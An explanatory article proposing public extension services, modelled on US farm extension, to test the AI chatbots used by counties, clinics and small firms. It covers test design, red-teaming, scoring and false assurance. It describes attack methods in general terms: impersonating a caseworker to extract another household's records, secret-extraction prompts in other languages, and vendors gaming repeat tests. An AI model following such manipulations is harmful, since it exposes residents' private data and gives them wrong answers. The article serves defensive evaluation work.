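# Public extension services for AI safety evaluation

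## What an extension service is, and which organizations lack AI evaluation skills

An extension service is a publicly supported body whose staff bring expert knowledge to organizations in person, usually free or at a subsidized price. The model comes from American farming, where county agents have taught farmers the findings of state universities since 1914. A public extension service for AI safety evaluation would do similar work for councils, clinics, schools, charities and small firms. Its staff would test the AI systems these organizations use, help them fix the problems found, and help again when something goes wrong.

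A hypothetical county plans to put a chatbot on its benefits page, where residents will ask whether they qualify for help with food or rent. A vendor built the chatbot on a large AI company's language model (a program that generates text from patterns in its training data) and loaded it with the county's leaflets. The benefits staff know the rules and the IT staff know the website, but no employee has ever tested such a system. Nobody can say how often it gets an income limit wrong, whether it does worse in Spanish, or whether a resident could prompt it to disclose information about another household.

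The county is invented, but its situation is ordinary. In September 2026 the US federal government opened America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, deadlines and eligibility, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Local governments in central Oregon already use chatbots to search documents and draft press releases, and *AI Chatbots Assist With Central Oregon Government Work* (Franke, 2026) describes a region-wide discussion there about how, or whether, AI should deal with the public. A large state can prepare a chatbot for public use, but few counties have an equivalent of California's Office of Data and Innovation. That office tested its AskCA assistant on more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and over 100 other users before it opened a public pilot, according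 to *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services* (2026).

In the county's story, the AI company is the *developer* because it built the model, and the county is the *deployer* because it puts the system to use. *Evaluation* means structured testing of what an AI system does, how often it fails and how badly, such as running 500 benefits questions with known answers through the chatbot and counting the errors. *Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by posing as a caseworker to get private records. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a family going without food aid because the chatbot told them they earned too much. If the county takes help from an extension service, it becomes that service's *client*.

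### The Smith-Lever model

American farmers had formed clubs and read agricultural periodicals since the early nineteenth century, and the Morrill Act of 1862 led to "land-grant" universities with a mission to teach agriculture and the mechanical arts. Most farmers never attended one, so the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 paid the universities to reach them through extension services. *The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes the three tiers of the resulting system. The US Department of Agriculture distributes federal money and sets general direction. The universities employ subject specialists and supply research and teaching material. Agents in county and regional offices work with farmers and other residents, and adapt the material to local conditions.

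Agents work with farmers personally, through visits, office calls, telephone consultations, letters written for one farm, and above all demonstrations. In a field demonstration, the agent grows a crop by the recommended method on local ground so that farmers can compare it with what they grow themselves. A farmer who has read in a bulletin that a seed variety does well in the state can see on a demonstration plot how it does in the county's soil. Agents also bring back problems that researchers have not yet studied.

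Different levels of government share the cost. The main Smith-Lever grants came to $325 million in fiscal year 2024. Congress divides this money by each state's share of the rural and farm population, and most recipients must match it dollar for dollar from non-federal sources, usually the state legislature. Total federal extension funding that year, including competitive grants, was $561.7 million.

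An AI version could keep this division of labour. A small group of specialists at a university or national institute would design tests and track new kinds of attack. Local agents would know the clients and run the tests on each client's own system with its staff present. They would report unfamiliar failures to the specialists, who could add them to the tests for other clients.

Regulators, auditors and consultants also send experts into organizations, but their roles differ from an extension agent's. A regulator enforces legal duties and can impose penalties, while an extension agent works by invitation and cannot compel anything. An auditor checks an organization against a standard and gives an opinion for outsiders to rely on, while an extension agent reports findings to the client and helps fix the problems they reveal. Consultants do the most similar daily work, since they also give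 advice and fix problems. But a consultancy serves whoever can pay and has commercial reasons to keep its methods private, whereas an extension service exists for organizations that cannot pay the full price and is supposed to share its methods as widely as it can.

### Frazier's "AI Extension"

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025), in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?*, asked Congress to direct public universities to help small businesses use AI, much as Smith-Lever directed them to help farmers. He worries that small businesses are at a competitive disadvantage because, unlike large companies, they don't have staff who study how to use AI, and academic papers and podcasts seldom contain anything their owners can apply. He hopes that university staff working in local communities would narrow that gap, make small firms less dependent on the largest technology companies, and draw young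 people into public service in rural areas.

Frazier's proposal treats safety as part of being a good customer. Extension staff would warn businesses against relying on AI too heavily and teach them to judge products critically. His examples are a hiring tool that favours the wrong applicants because of unrepresentative training data, and vendors who exaggerate what their tools can do. He does not propose that extension staff test clients' systems, keep a shared red team, or respond to incidents, so support for his plan is not necessarily support for those services. Teaching a business owner to ask better questions requires a good teacher and a syllabus, while testing the owner's system requires access to it, technical skill, and someone to take responsibility for the result. The National Science Foundation's AI-Ready America hubs are also closer to Frazier's idea than to a shared testing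 service.

In *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, a second proposal from the same winter, Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu (2025) call for a federal hub of experts who would train and advise groups of state and local officials on buying and using AI. They argue that training every relevant employee, or hiring new experts in each agency, would be too expensive. Agencies would not need the hub's approval for anything, so it would act as an extension service rather than a regulator. Its experts would mostly help agencies through procurement and teach them about unexpected AI behaviour, so hands-on testing is not central to this plan either.

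### Who lacks the skills

State governments should be among the better-equipped deployers of AI, but they report being short of staff. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed the officials in charge of AI in 33 states and territories and published the results on 17 November 2026. According to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), 97% of respondents had AI policies or guidance, and 83% had a process for reviewing uses that agencies propose. But 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Only 44% could set statewide AI policies and standards on their own, another 16% shared that authority, and just over half could enforce compliance.

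Funding may be improving. A year earlier, only 25% of state chief information officers reported dedicated AI funding in another NASCIO survey, according to Smart Cities Dive, though the two surveys questioned different officials. More staff would not necessarily mean more testers. The nonprofit Govern for America asked AI and technology chiefs in 11 states which supporting roles they needed, and the answers StateScoop lists are an AI director, a product manager and a policy manager.

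NASCIO's figures cover staff, money and powers, which are only indirect measures of the ability to test AI. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring that ability. It finds that few states have a systematic way to evaluate the public value of the AI they have deployed, even though governance frameworks are now common. Neither study covers counties and towns. They are unlikely to be better off, and a state AI officer responsible for executive-branch agencies has no obvious duty to help them.

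The evidence for hospitals is much more direct, because a national survey asks them whether they check AI models on their own patients' data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers for predictive AI, meaning software that produces risk scores such as the chance that a patient will be readmitted. In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used such software had tested at least some of it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Testing rates differed widely between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems. The figures below appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since they fit the totals for that group.

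| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested it locally | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Accuracy, hospitals in systems | 66% | 76% |
| Bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |
| Bias, hospitals in systems | 46% | 62% |

The gap in testing for accuracy grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in one year. Size alone accounts for only part of it, since 65% of small hospitals tested for accuracy, against 74% of large ones. Belonging to a system seems to matter more, possibly because the survey asks about evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can count work that a central team did for the whole group. A hospital system is in effect a private version of shared provision. Systems also tend to have more money, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing, but it is consistent with the idea that pooled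 expertise helps. A separate study reported by Healthcare Dive similarly found that hospitals with the skills to build their own models were more likely to test models on their own data.

These are self-reports from the roughly half of hospitals that answered. Respondents were supposed to be the people who knew most about their hospital's IT, but 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy.

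Generative AI, the kind that writes text, has since spread faster than predictive AI did. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it built into their electronic records in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 61%, or 77% if tools outside the records system are included. Patients can now use a chatbot at 32% of hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI but did not consistently check it for accuracy, check it for bias or monitor it after launch, Everson and colleagues found that 28% had already adopted generative AI.

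Smaller hospitals get plenty of advice on AI. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) advises rural hospitals to "pressure-test vendor claims" and revalidate every AI tool each year. This is sensible, but someone has to do the work. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (July 2026) reports that clinics for poor and rural patients often lack informatics staff and the means to audit software. It recommends measures including shared resources and phased audit requirements, so that strict rules don't leave only wealthy health systems able to use AI.

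There is less evidence on small firms, and much of it isn't about testing. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned interviews with 3,500 private firms in early 2025. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% of firms used AI, limited skills were among the most common barriers, and 84% of the firms using AI said that a person gave at least some input to its output or checked it. Reading a marketing email before it is sent can catch errors, but this kind of check doesn't work for a chatbot that answers customers when no staff are there, and it can't show how often a system fails on cases nobody read. In Australia, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) scored 418 organizations with 20 or more staff on 45 practices, including testing and monitoring. The average score was 43 out of 100, even with half marks for practices that an organization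 had only planned. Nearly half of the leading group had 1,000 or more employees, as did a quarter of the weakest group. Large organizations can neglect testing too, but they can hire people to do it.

### The economic case for sharing

A shortage of skills does not by itself justify a public service. Small firms also lack lawyers, but they usually hire one when they need one. The argument for shared and subsidized testing has four steps, each supporting a slightly different conclusion.

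The first is that expertise has a high fixed cost. A county must pay a competent tester's salary and training costs whether it has one chatbot or twenty, and a county with one chatbot cannot keep a tester busy.

Second, tests are reusable. Once somebody has written a good set of benefits questions and a list of tricks for extracting private data, the next county can use most of it. If building the tests and the skill costs *F*, and applying them to one client costs *c*, then *n* clients pay a total of *n*(*F* + *c*) working alone, but *F* + *nc* if they share. With invented figures of $100,000 for *F*, $10,000 for *c* and 50 counties, sharing reduces each county's bill from $110,000 to $12,000.

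That is a strong argument for pooling but not yet for a subsidy, since fifty counties could form a cooperative and split the bill. The third step justifies public money, because most of the harm from a bad system falls on third parties. If the chatbot wrongly turns a family away, the family bears the loss, and both the family and the county may never learn of the mistake. Suppose testing costs $12,000 and is worth $8,000 to the county in avoided complaints and rework, and $30,000 to its residents. A county that considers only its own budget will refuse to pay, even though the total benefit is $38,000. A subsidy of a little over $4,000 would change its decision. The gap may be smaller for a county than for a private firm whose customers can be harmed without noticing, because governments care about their residents to some degree.

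A buyer who cannot test an AI system usually cannot judge a tester either. A report with no serious findings looks the same whether the system was sound or the tester was careless, and the client may not find out which for years, if ever, so careful testers struggle to charge more than careless ones. Small firms also have no obvious adviser to ask. In a 2026 British survey, Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*, 64% said they turn to their accountant for advice on technology. A public service with salaried testers has less reason to do careless work for profit, but it is not the only remedy. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the memo by Kawakami and colleagues, followed it in September 2026 with a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help assign auditors to audits. Accreditation would help clients choose a tester,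 but they would still have to find the money and someone to act on the report.

The case for sharing depends on *F* being large relative to *c*. If working alone still costs $110,000 but $90,000 of that is for work specific to each client, sharing lowers the price only to $90,400. One of the most important facts to establish about such a service is therefore how much of a test carries over from one client to the next. Evidence from farming does not directly answer this question.

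### Whether vendors should do the testing instead

Many people's first reaction is that the county should not need any of this, because the companies that built and sold the chatbot should make sure it works. There are good reasons for this view. The developer knows the model best and is the only party that can retrain it. It can also fix a fault once for every customer, which is more efficient than anything an extension service can offer. Free public testing could also weaken vendors' incentive to sell sound products, since taxpayers would be funding their quality control.

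Many failures appear only when a particular client uses the system. The standard example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, the leading US supplier of hospital records software. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper of May 2026, recounts that researchers who tested the model on patients outside the original evaluation measured an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare to such differences between the evaluation population and the clinic's population. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of October 2026, reports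 that KATE, a system for sorting emergency patients by urgency, was right for 78.5% of adults and 67.1% of children. A children's hospital that relied on a single overall score would overestimate KATE's accuracy for its patients.

Both examples are predictive models, so the evidence for chatbots comes more from reasoning than from measurement, though the reasoning is fairly solid. The county's chatbot answers from the county's leaflets, so an out-of-date leaflet will cause errors that no test at the developer's offices could reveal. Kawakami and colleagues add that generative AI makes buying a system harder to distinguish from building one, because agencies increasingly buy a general service and build their own application on it. An agency that does this becomes part of the supply chain. Kawakami and colleagues also read recent AI regulation as dividing liability between the vendor and the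 agency that deploys the system.

The reply establishes that somebody must test on site, but not that the public should pay for all of the testing. A county could require local testing in the contract and make the vendor pay for it, and probably should when buying an expensive system from a large supplier. The county would still need someone working for it who could tell whether the vendor had tested the right things. If a local test finds a fault in the underlying model, the developer should fix it, preferably before other counties encounter it.

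## How a shared service would test a client's AI system

An *engagement* is one piece of work for one client, from the first request to the report and a retest. For the county with the benefits chatbot, it might begin with an email from the benefits office and end two months later, when the testers repeat their questions and find that the errors are gone.

At least one university already offers part of this for free. At Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, students red-team AI tools for public service organizations that lack the resources to do it themselves. Alexios Mantzarlis, who created a red team for harmful content in Google's Gemini, runs the clinic and recruits the best students from a course on online trust and safety. According to the application form, Cornell Tech's *SETS AI Content Red Team Clinic*, the students discuss the tool's purpose and risks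 with the client, make several hundred mostly prompt-based attempts to get around its protections, and write a report with recommendations. They don't do penetration testing (breaking into the computers and networks around the tool), supply ready-made fixes or issue a certificate. The clinic does not appear to have published any results or named a client, so it is evidence of what a small service can offer, but not of whether clients benefit.

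Singapore has published more detail. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), pairs organizations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. Its report on a 2025 pilot, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, covers 17 deployers and 16 testers. According to the OECD, the scheme has continued since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. *Jingjai*, a case study from the sandbox, describes the testing of one chatbot, from risk assessment to findings. KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank, uses Jingjai to answer employees' questions about insurance and other benefits, so it is fairly similar to the county's chatbot. But KBTG has technical staff that few counties could match, and Vulcan, which tested Jingjai, sells AI security products.

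| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | A request and a description of the system | A decision to test now, later or not at all |
| Scope and access | Permission from client and vendor, a working connection | A written agreement on what testers may do |
| Harms and adversaries | Staff knowledge, past complaints | A ranked list of failures to look for |
| Test design | The ranked list, the client's rules, typical questions | Test cases with expected answers |
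| Automated runs | Test cases | A log of every answer |
| Human red-teaming | The ranked list, weak spots in the log | Attacks that worked, with exact prompts |
| Scoring | Answers and a written standard | Confirmed failures, sorted by severity |
| Report | Confirmed failures | Findings, recommendations and a list of what nobody tested |
| Fixes and retest | The repaired system and the original tests | Evidence on whether the repairs worked |

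### Intake, scope and access

Applicants to the Cornell clinic describe their organization, their tool and how testers could access it. A service with more applicants than its testers can handle would also need to know who relies on the system, what happens to them when it is wrong, whether it can take actions such as changing a record, and when it goes live. A chatbot that tells families whether they qualify for food aid should be tested before a tool that drafts press releases, even if the press office applied first.

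Triage cannot solve the problem of late requests. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. One of its main conclusions, as summarized in the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, is that red-teaming can be more effective on a system in development than on a finished one. A county that applies a week before launch will learn about faults it has no time to repair, and may launch anyway.

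The client and the testers then agree on what to test. The AI Verify Foundation's rules for the Singapore pilot required tests of the whole application, not only the underlying model. Besides the model, the county's chatbot contains standing instructions from the vendor, a search function that picks passages from the leaflets, and perhaps a link to case records. A fault in any of these can cause the chatbot to give a resident a wrong answer. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that tests of a language model alone will miss failures in its interactions with other services.

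The agreement should also say whether the testers will attack the live chatbot or a copy, which records they may try to extract (preferably invented ones), whom they should call if they find a real leak, and who may see the report. The vendor has to consent too, because its contract may forbid adversarial testing and because several thousand hostile prompts look like a real attack.

Automated testing needs an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions and collect the answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), a case study of a Malaysian application, lists API access among its main lessons. Without an API, a person has to type in each question. Vulcan ran 1,276 test cases on Jingjai, which at two minutes each would take a typist more than 42 hours for a single pass. Deeper access helps testers diagnose errors. If they can see which leaflet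 passages the chatbot retrieved, they can tell whether a wrong income limit came from the search, the leaflet or the model, and therefore who should fix it.

### Choosing harms and writing tests

Next, the testers and the benefits staff list what could go wrong and who might cause it. Some failures require an adversary, such as a scammer after private records or a prankster who wants a screenshot of something obscene under the county's logo. Many of the worst failures involve no adversary, so a test plan that considered only attackers could miss them. For example, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave users advice that would have led them to break the law. Journalists caught the problem, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city's new mayor announced in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down.

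A shared service can start from a standard list. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists four risks covered by IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications: hallucination (invented facts), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack. But standard lists omit local problems. For Jingjai, Vulcan took eight threats from its existing catalogue and added three for Thailand: insults to the monarchy (a crime there), the border dispute with Cambodia, and prejudice based on where people live and how much money they have. The chatbot handled the first two well but showed bias against people from rural areas compared with people from Bangkok. A tester using a list written abroad would probably not have looked for this bias.

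The people most likely to suffer from a fault usually aren't there to help draw up the list. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and found that risks to vulnerable users often stayed invisible until after deployment. The county could reduce this problem by inviting a caseworker, a food bank volunteer and a few benefit recipients to the meeting. This would take an afternoon and might well improve the tests more than another hundred prompts would.

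Testers then turn each item on the list into a set of test cases with expected answers, and they struggle with this step. In the Singapore pilot, 13 of the 17 participants told the AI Verify Foundation that finding the right test data was a major challenge. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content in applications open to the public. Most wrote tests for the particular use.

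The economic case for sharing depends on how much of a test can be reused from one client to the next, which these cases show only in part. Attacks are easy to reuse. Vulcan reached its total of 1,276 by combining 11 threats with 29 attack techniques from its own library and four ways of writing (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters). It needed no data from KBTG, although native Thai speakers had to write some of the prompts. Accuracy tests are harder to reuse because the right answers differ between organizations. But counties in the same state apply mostly the same food-aid rules, so a single set of benefits questions could serve all fifty, with local additions for offices, deadlines and county programmes. A service for fifty unrelated small firms would save much less.

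### Automated runs and the meaning of a clean result

In an automated run, a program sends each question to the chatbot and records the reply. It should send each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. IMDA saw this in January 2026, when more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated applications reveal secrets. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that an application would sometimes withhold its secret on one try and reveal it on another, even when the prompt was the same.

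Suppose the testers draw 300 conversations at random from normal use, and the chatbot makes no mistake in any of them. It may still make mistakes. If it fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

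A chatbot that failed in more than about 1% of conversations would pass the test less than one time in twenty. But a chatbot that passes could still fail about 100 times in a month of 10,000 conversations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, and a test of this size cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The bound after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*, so the testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring it down to ten failures a month. The bound is much weaker for any group that makes up a small part of the sample. If 30 of the 300 conversations were in Spanish, a clean result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% for Spanish speakers. If the testers find one failure among the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, so it would be cheating to fix that error and call the result clean.

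The calculation also assumes that the test questions are independent and represent what residents will ask, and both conditions are hard to meet. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent, since one out-of-date leaflet would make all ten answers wrong. Before launch there are no real conversations to sample, so the testers must take questions from the telephone helpline or a neighbouring county's chatbot, and residents may type different things from what they would ask a person. The failure rate is therefore usually less certain than the formula suggests.

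### Human red-teaming

Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to work, so their success rate does not estimate how often the system fails in normal use. Suppose a student poses as a caseworker 300 times and obtains another household's details in 45 of those attempts. That 15% rate applies only to conversations in which someone tries this trick. If the system handles about 10,000 conversations a month and only one in 50,000 includes the trick, someone will try it about once every five months and succeed about once every 33 months.

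If conversations of type *i* make up a share *wᵢ* of normal use, and the system fails in a fraction *fᵢ* of them, the overall failure rate is the sum of the products *wᵢfᵢ*. A red-teamer can measure *fᵢ* for a few promising types of attack, but learns almost nothing about *wᵢ*. But a deliberate attacker does not care about *wᵢ*. Anyone who finds the caseworker trick can use it a thousand times or post it online, so the student's finding is serious even though almost no resident would stumble on it.

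If all the student's attempts fail, the county learns only that this student did not get in with these methods in this much time. In general, as CSET notes, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

Human testers are worth the expense because they can change course when they notice something interesting. Jingjai was supposed to give factual information about benefits, not advice. When a tester told it in Thai to write a fortune-cookie message that included the best shares to buy, it named specific ones, which a regulator might regard as investment advice. Human testers can also exploit differences between languages. In IMDA's 2026 exercise, a participant working in English needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret, while asking in Khmer whether the application knew any special words was enough. This is one comparison from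 one simulated application, but it is a good reason to recruit testers who speak the languages of the client's users.

### Scoring the answers

Somebody then has to decide which answers count as failures, because red-teamers tend to flag too many. In the first Singapore challenge, in late 2024, participants looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) records that participants at the in-person event flagged 2,209 responses, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335. Online participants flagged 3,104, of which annotators accepted 1,887. Annotators thus rejected about 40% of the flagged responses in each group, so a service that reported raw counts would overstate the failures, which would alarm its clients and annoy their vendors.

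Human scorers disagree, get tired and are too slow for thousands of answers, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. According to the AI Verify Foundation, 14 of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot were tested with AI judges, 13 with human reviewers and 10 with fixed rules, many with more than one method. AI judges also make mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a judge that decided with 92% accuracy whether an attack had succeeded. Suppose a judge that is 92% accurate on both correct and wrong answers marks 1,000 answers from the county's chatbot, 10 of which are wrong. It will catch about nine of the wrong answers but also flag about 79 correct ones. A benefits officer could separate the real errors from the false alarms in an hour or two by reading the 88 flagged answers, much less time than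 reading all 1,000 would take. Without that check, the measured failure rate would be nearly 9%, when the true rate is 1%.

A general score can also hide an error in the one fact that matters. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a tool that summarizes colonoscopy reports. A standard measure of completeness may give every claim in the report equal weight, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless even if the rest is complete. For the county, the fact that matters is the income limit.

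In the Jingjai results, attacks in Romanized Thai succeeded less often than attacks in other formats. Vulcan found that this was because the chatbot did not understand the prompts well enough to obey them, not because it was more secure. A scorer who counts every harmless reply as a pass will give the best marks to a useless system. A shared service can avoid this by including ordinary questions in every language and scoring helpfulness alongside safety.

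Even a correct attack success rate, such as 12%, is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, as the testers of the Malaysian application found. CSET suggests testing the model both with and without its protections. A shared service could also compare the client's results with those from the same tests on other counties' chatbots, which few private testers could do.

### The report, the repairs and the retest

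A good report gives the exact prompt and reply for every serious failure, the date and version of the system, and a list of what the testers did not try. It also assigns each repair to somebody who can make it. The county can replace an old leaflet, the vendor can change the chatbot's instructions or restrict what it retrieves, and a fault in the model's training has to go to the developer.

Even when a test is free, fixing the problems it finds takes a lot of the client's staff time. On Jingjai, a Vulcan team of fewer than three people needed about two weeks in total to analyse the risks, design and run the tests, and summarize the findings. KBTG had two of its own people on the project for about four weeks, during the tests and afterwards. KBTG, which has a technology company's workforce, therefore probably spent more staff time than Vulcan did. The Cornell clinic gives recommendations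 but leaves implementation to the client, which is reasonable for a group of students, but a county with no developers of its own would need more help.

The repair may also make the system worse in other ways. In the most informative case, University of Pittsburgh researchers did roughly what an extension service would do. In 2024 they red-teamed an election chatbot for Spotlight PA, an independent Pennsylvania newsroom, before its launch, and analysed more than 3,000 queries and replies in the run-up to the vote. Silva, Franz and Kroehler (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming a Newsbot*, judged the tool relatively safe because the newsroom had built it around prepared questions and answers. The same design left it unable to answer many of the questions that users might ask. They also found that checking translations took people a lot of time, and that vague or evasive replies could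 damage readers' trust even when they were accurate. A benefits chatbot that refers every hard question to the telephone line would pass most safety tests but might be of little use to the county that bought it.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming is performative unless the organization tracks the problems found, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. The testers should therefore repeat all their tests after the repairs, including those the system passed the first time. They should also try new attacks of the same kind, because a vendor can pass a repeat test by blocking the exact prompts in the report. IMDA staff quoted in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) recommend filters that assess a whole response over those that look for exact keywords.

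The system will keep changing after the retest. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, observes that models now update weekly, so annual certificates quickly go out of date. A county may not know that its vendor has switched models. Its contract should require notice of changes, and the service could rerun a small set of stored questions every month to detect unannounced ones. A major change calls for the full automated set and some fresh red-teaming. To re-establish the 1% bound, the testers need another 300 clean trials, because the earlier ones were run on the system before it changed. The testers must also keep their settings the same. When national AI safety institutes ran a joint test in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that small differences in method could have a large impact. A retest with different settings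 could therefore show an improvement that came from the settings rather than the system.

### False assurance

*False assurance* is confidence in a system's safety that its tests do not justify. According to CSET, it arises when an organization promises to red-team a model for safety, meaning it will try to measure how safe the model is, and the public hears a promise that the model will be safe. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed how organizations practise red-teaming and found wide differences in its purpose, methods and consequences. They accept that red-teaming can be useful, but argue that treating it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

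A competent test can do more harm than good if it gives the client false assurance. Suppose the county's chatbot gives wrong answers in 3% of conversations, and a caseworker who reviews them corrects 80% of the errors, leaving residents with wrong answers in 0.6% of conversations. An extension service tests the chatbot and helps cut its error rate to 1%. The county is reassured by the report and stops the reviews. Residents are now left with wrong answers in 1% of conversations, more than before the test, even though the chatbot itself makes fewer errors. These figures are invented, but organizations do have a reason to drop reviews, since they buy chatbots partly to save staff time.

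The Cornell clinic sensibly refuses to issue certificates, but a client can still announce that a university has tested its chatbot. A service could go further by putting the date, the version tested and an expiry date on the first page of its report, and by stating results as the number of failures per month that the tests could have missed. Before starting work, it could also ask which human checks the client intends to keep.

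### What the public exercises add

Large public events are another way to spread red-teaming beyond the AI companies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized with public bodies in 2024, and argues that such events give meaningful support to small and medium-sized firms.

The largest exercise in the United States was part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It enrolled 457 adults, who needed no technical experience, in an online contest in September and October 2024. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel planner invent facts, and a television guide reveal plot twists. These tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. The plot twists,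 for instance, represented private or dangerous information. The second exercise took place in person that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Organizers chose its red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA contest and divided them into two teams, which attacked models and office software from four owners. The third was the Singapore challenge on cultural stereotypes, which had 54 experts from nine countries in person and 308 participants from seven countries online.

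The Singapore results show why outsiders are useful, since a small team of English-speaking engineers would have found few of the problems that the participants did. IMDA told participants to write as ordinary users with no hostile purpose, and 86.1% of the successful in-person attempts needed only one prompt. For example, asking which Chinese city is the richest produced a stereotype. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, although IMDA acknowledges that this partly reflects the languages the participants knew best. It calls its findings "indicative signals".

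Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organizations submitted seven applications to NIST's pilot, and that NIST tested them using fixed prompts, red-teamers and people who used the applications normally. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
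| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but each row can be used to compare different tests of the same application. The travel planner would have looked almost faultless if it had been tested only with fixed prompts. The meal planner did much worse on fixed prompts than with real people, perhaps because its eight prompts included awkward requests, such as one for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". A service that runs only one kind of test will probably misjudge some of its clients' systems. Judging the answers was also difficult. In the uncalibrated round, NIST's annotators were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 times they could not tell.

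This evidence does not establish that the exercises helped small firms. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, do not report how many small firms took part, what they repaired, or whether their users were better off. The Singapore exercise tested models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and a national research programme, which are very different organizations from a clinic or a county. A county also could not assemble 457 people to test every chatbot. IMDA calls human red-teaming and annotation very resource-intensive, and intends to turn the data from its challenge into automated tests that others can run. Small organizations might gain more from those tests than from the events themselves.

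### What to share and what to leave to others

Much of the software and guidance for local testing is already free. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets testers write an evaluation once and run it on many models. Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red-teaming tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of national institutes, has published guidance on designing, coding, running and debugging automated evaluations.

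Free tools still need skilled users. Lempinen and colleagues report that Garak, a scanner for language models, relies heavily on fixed attacks and has a high margin of error. They also report that PyRIT, which automates red-teaming, requires a lot of skill in writing prompts and produces no formal report. Specialists at a state university could choose the tools, connect them to the common chatbot products and write the report templates once for all fifty counties. AI agents may take over some of the labour. In a Singapore government trial described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*, they greatly reduced the manual effort of testing chatbots but made some errors.

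Once the service shares its test questions, vendors can tune their products to pass them, which raises scores without benefiting residents. The service should publish some of its tests, so that vendors and counties can use them early, and keep others private for the final check.

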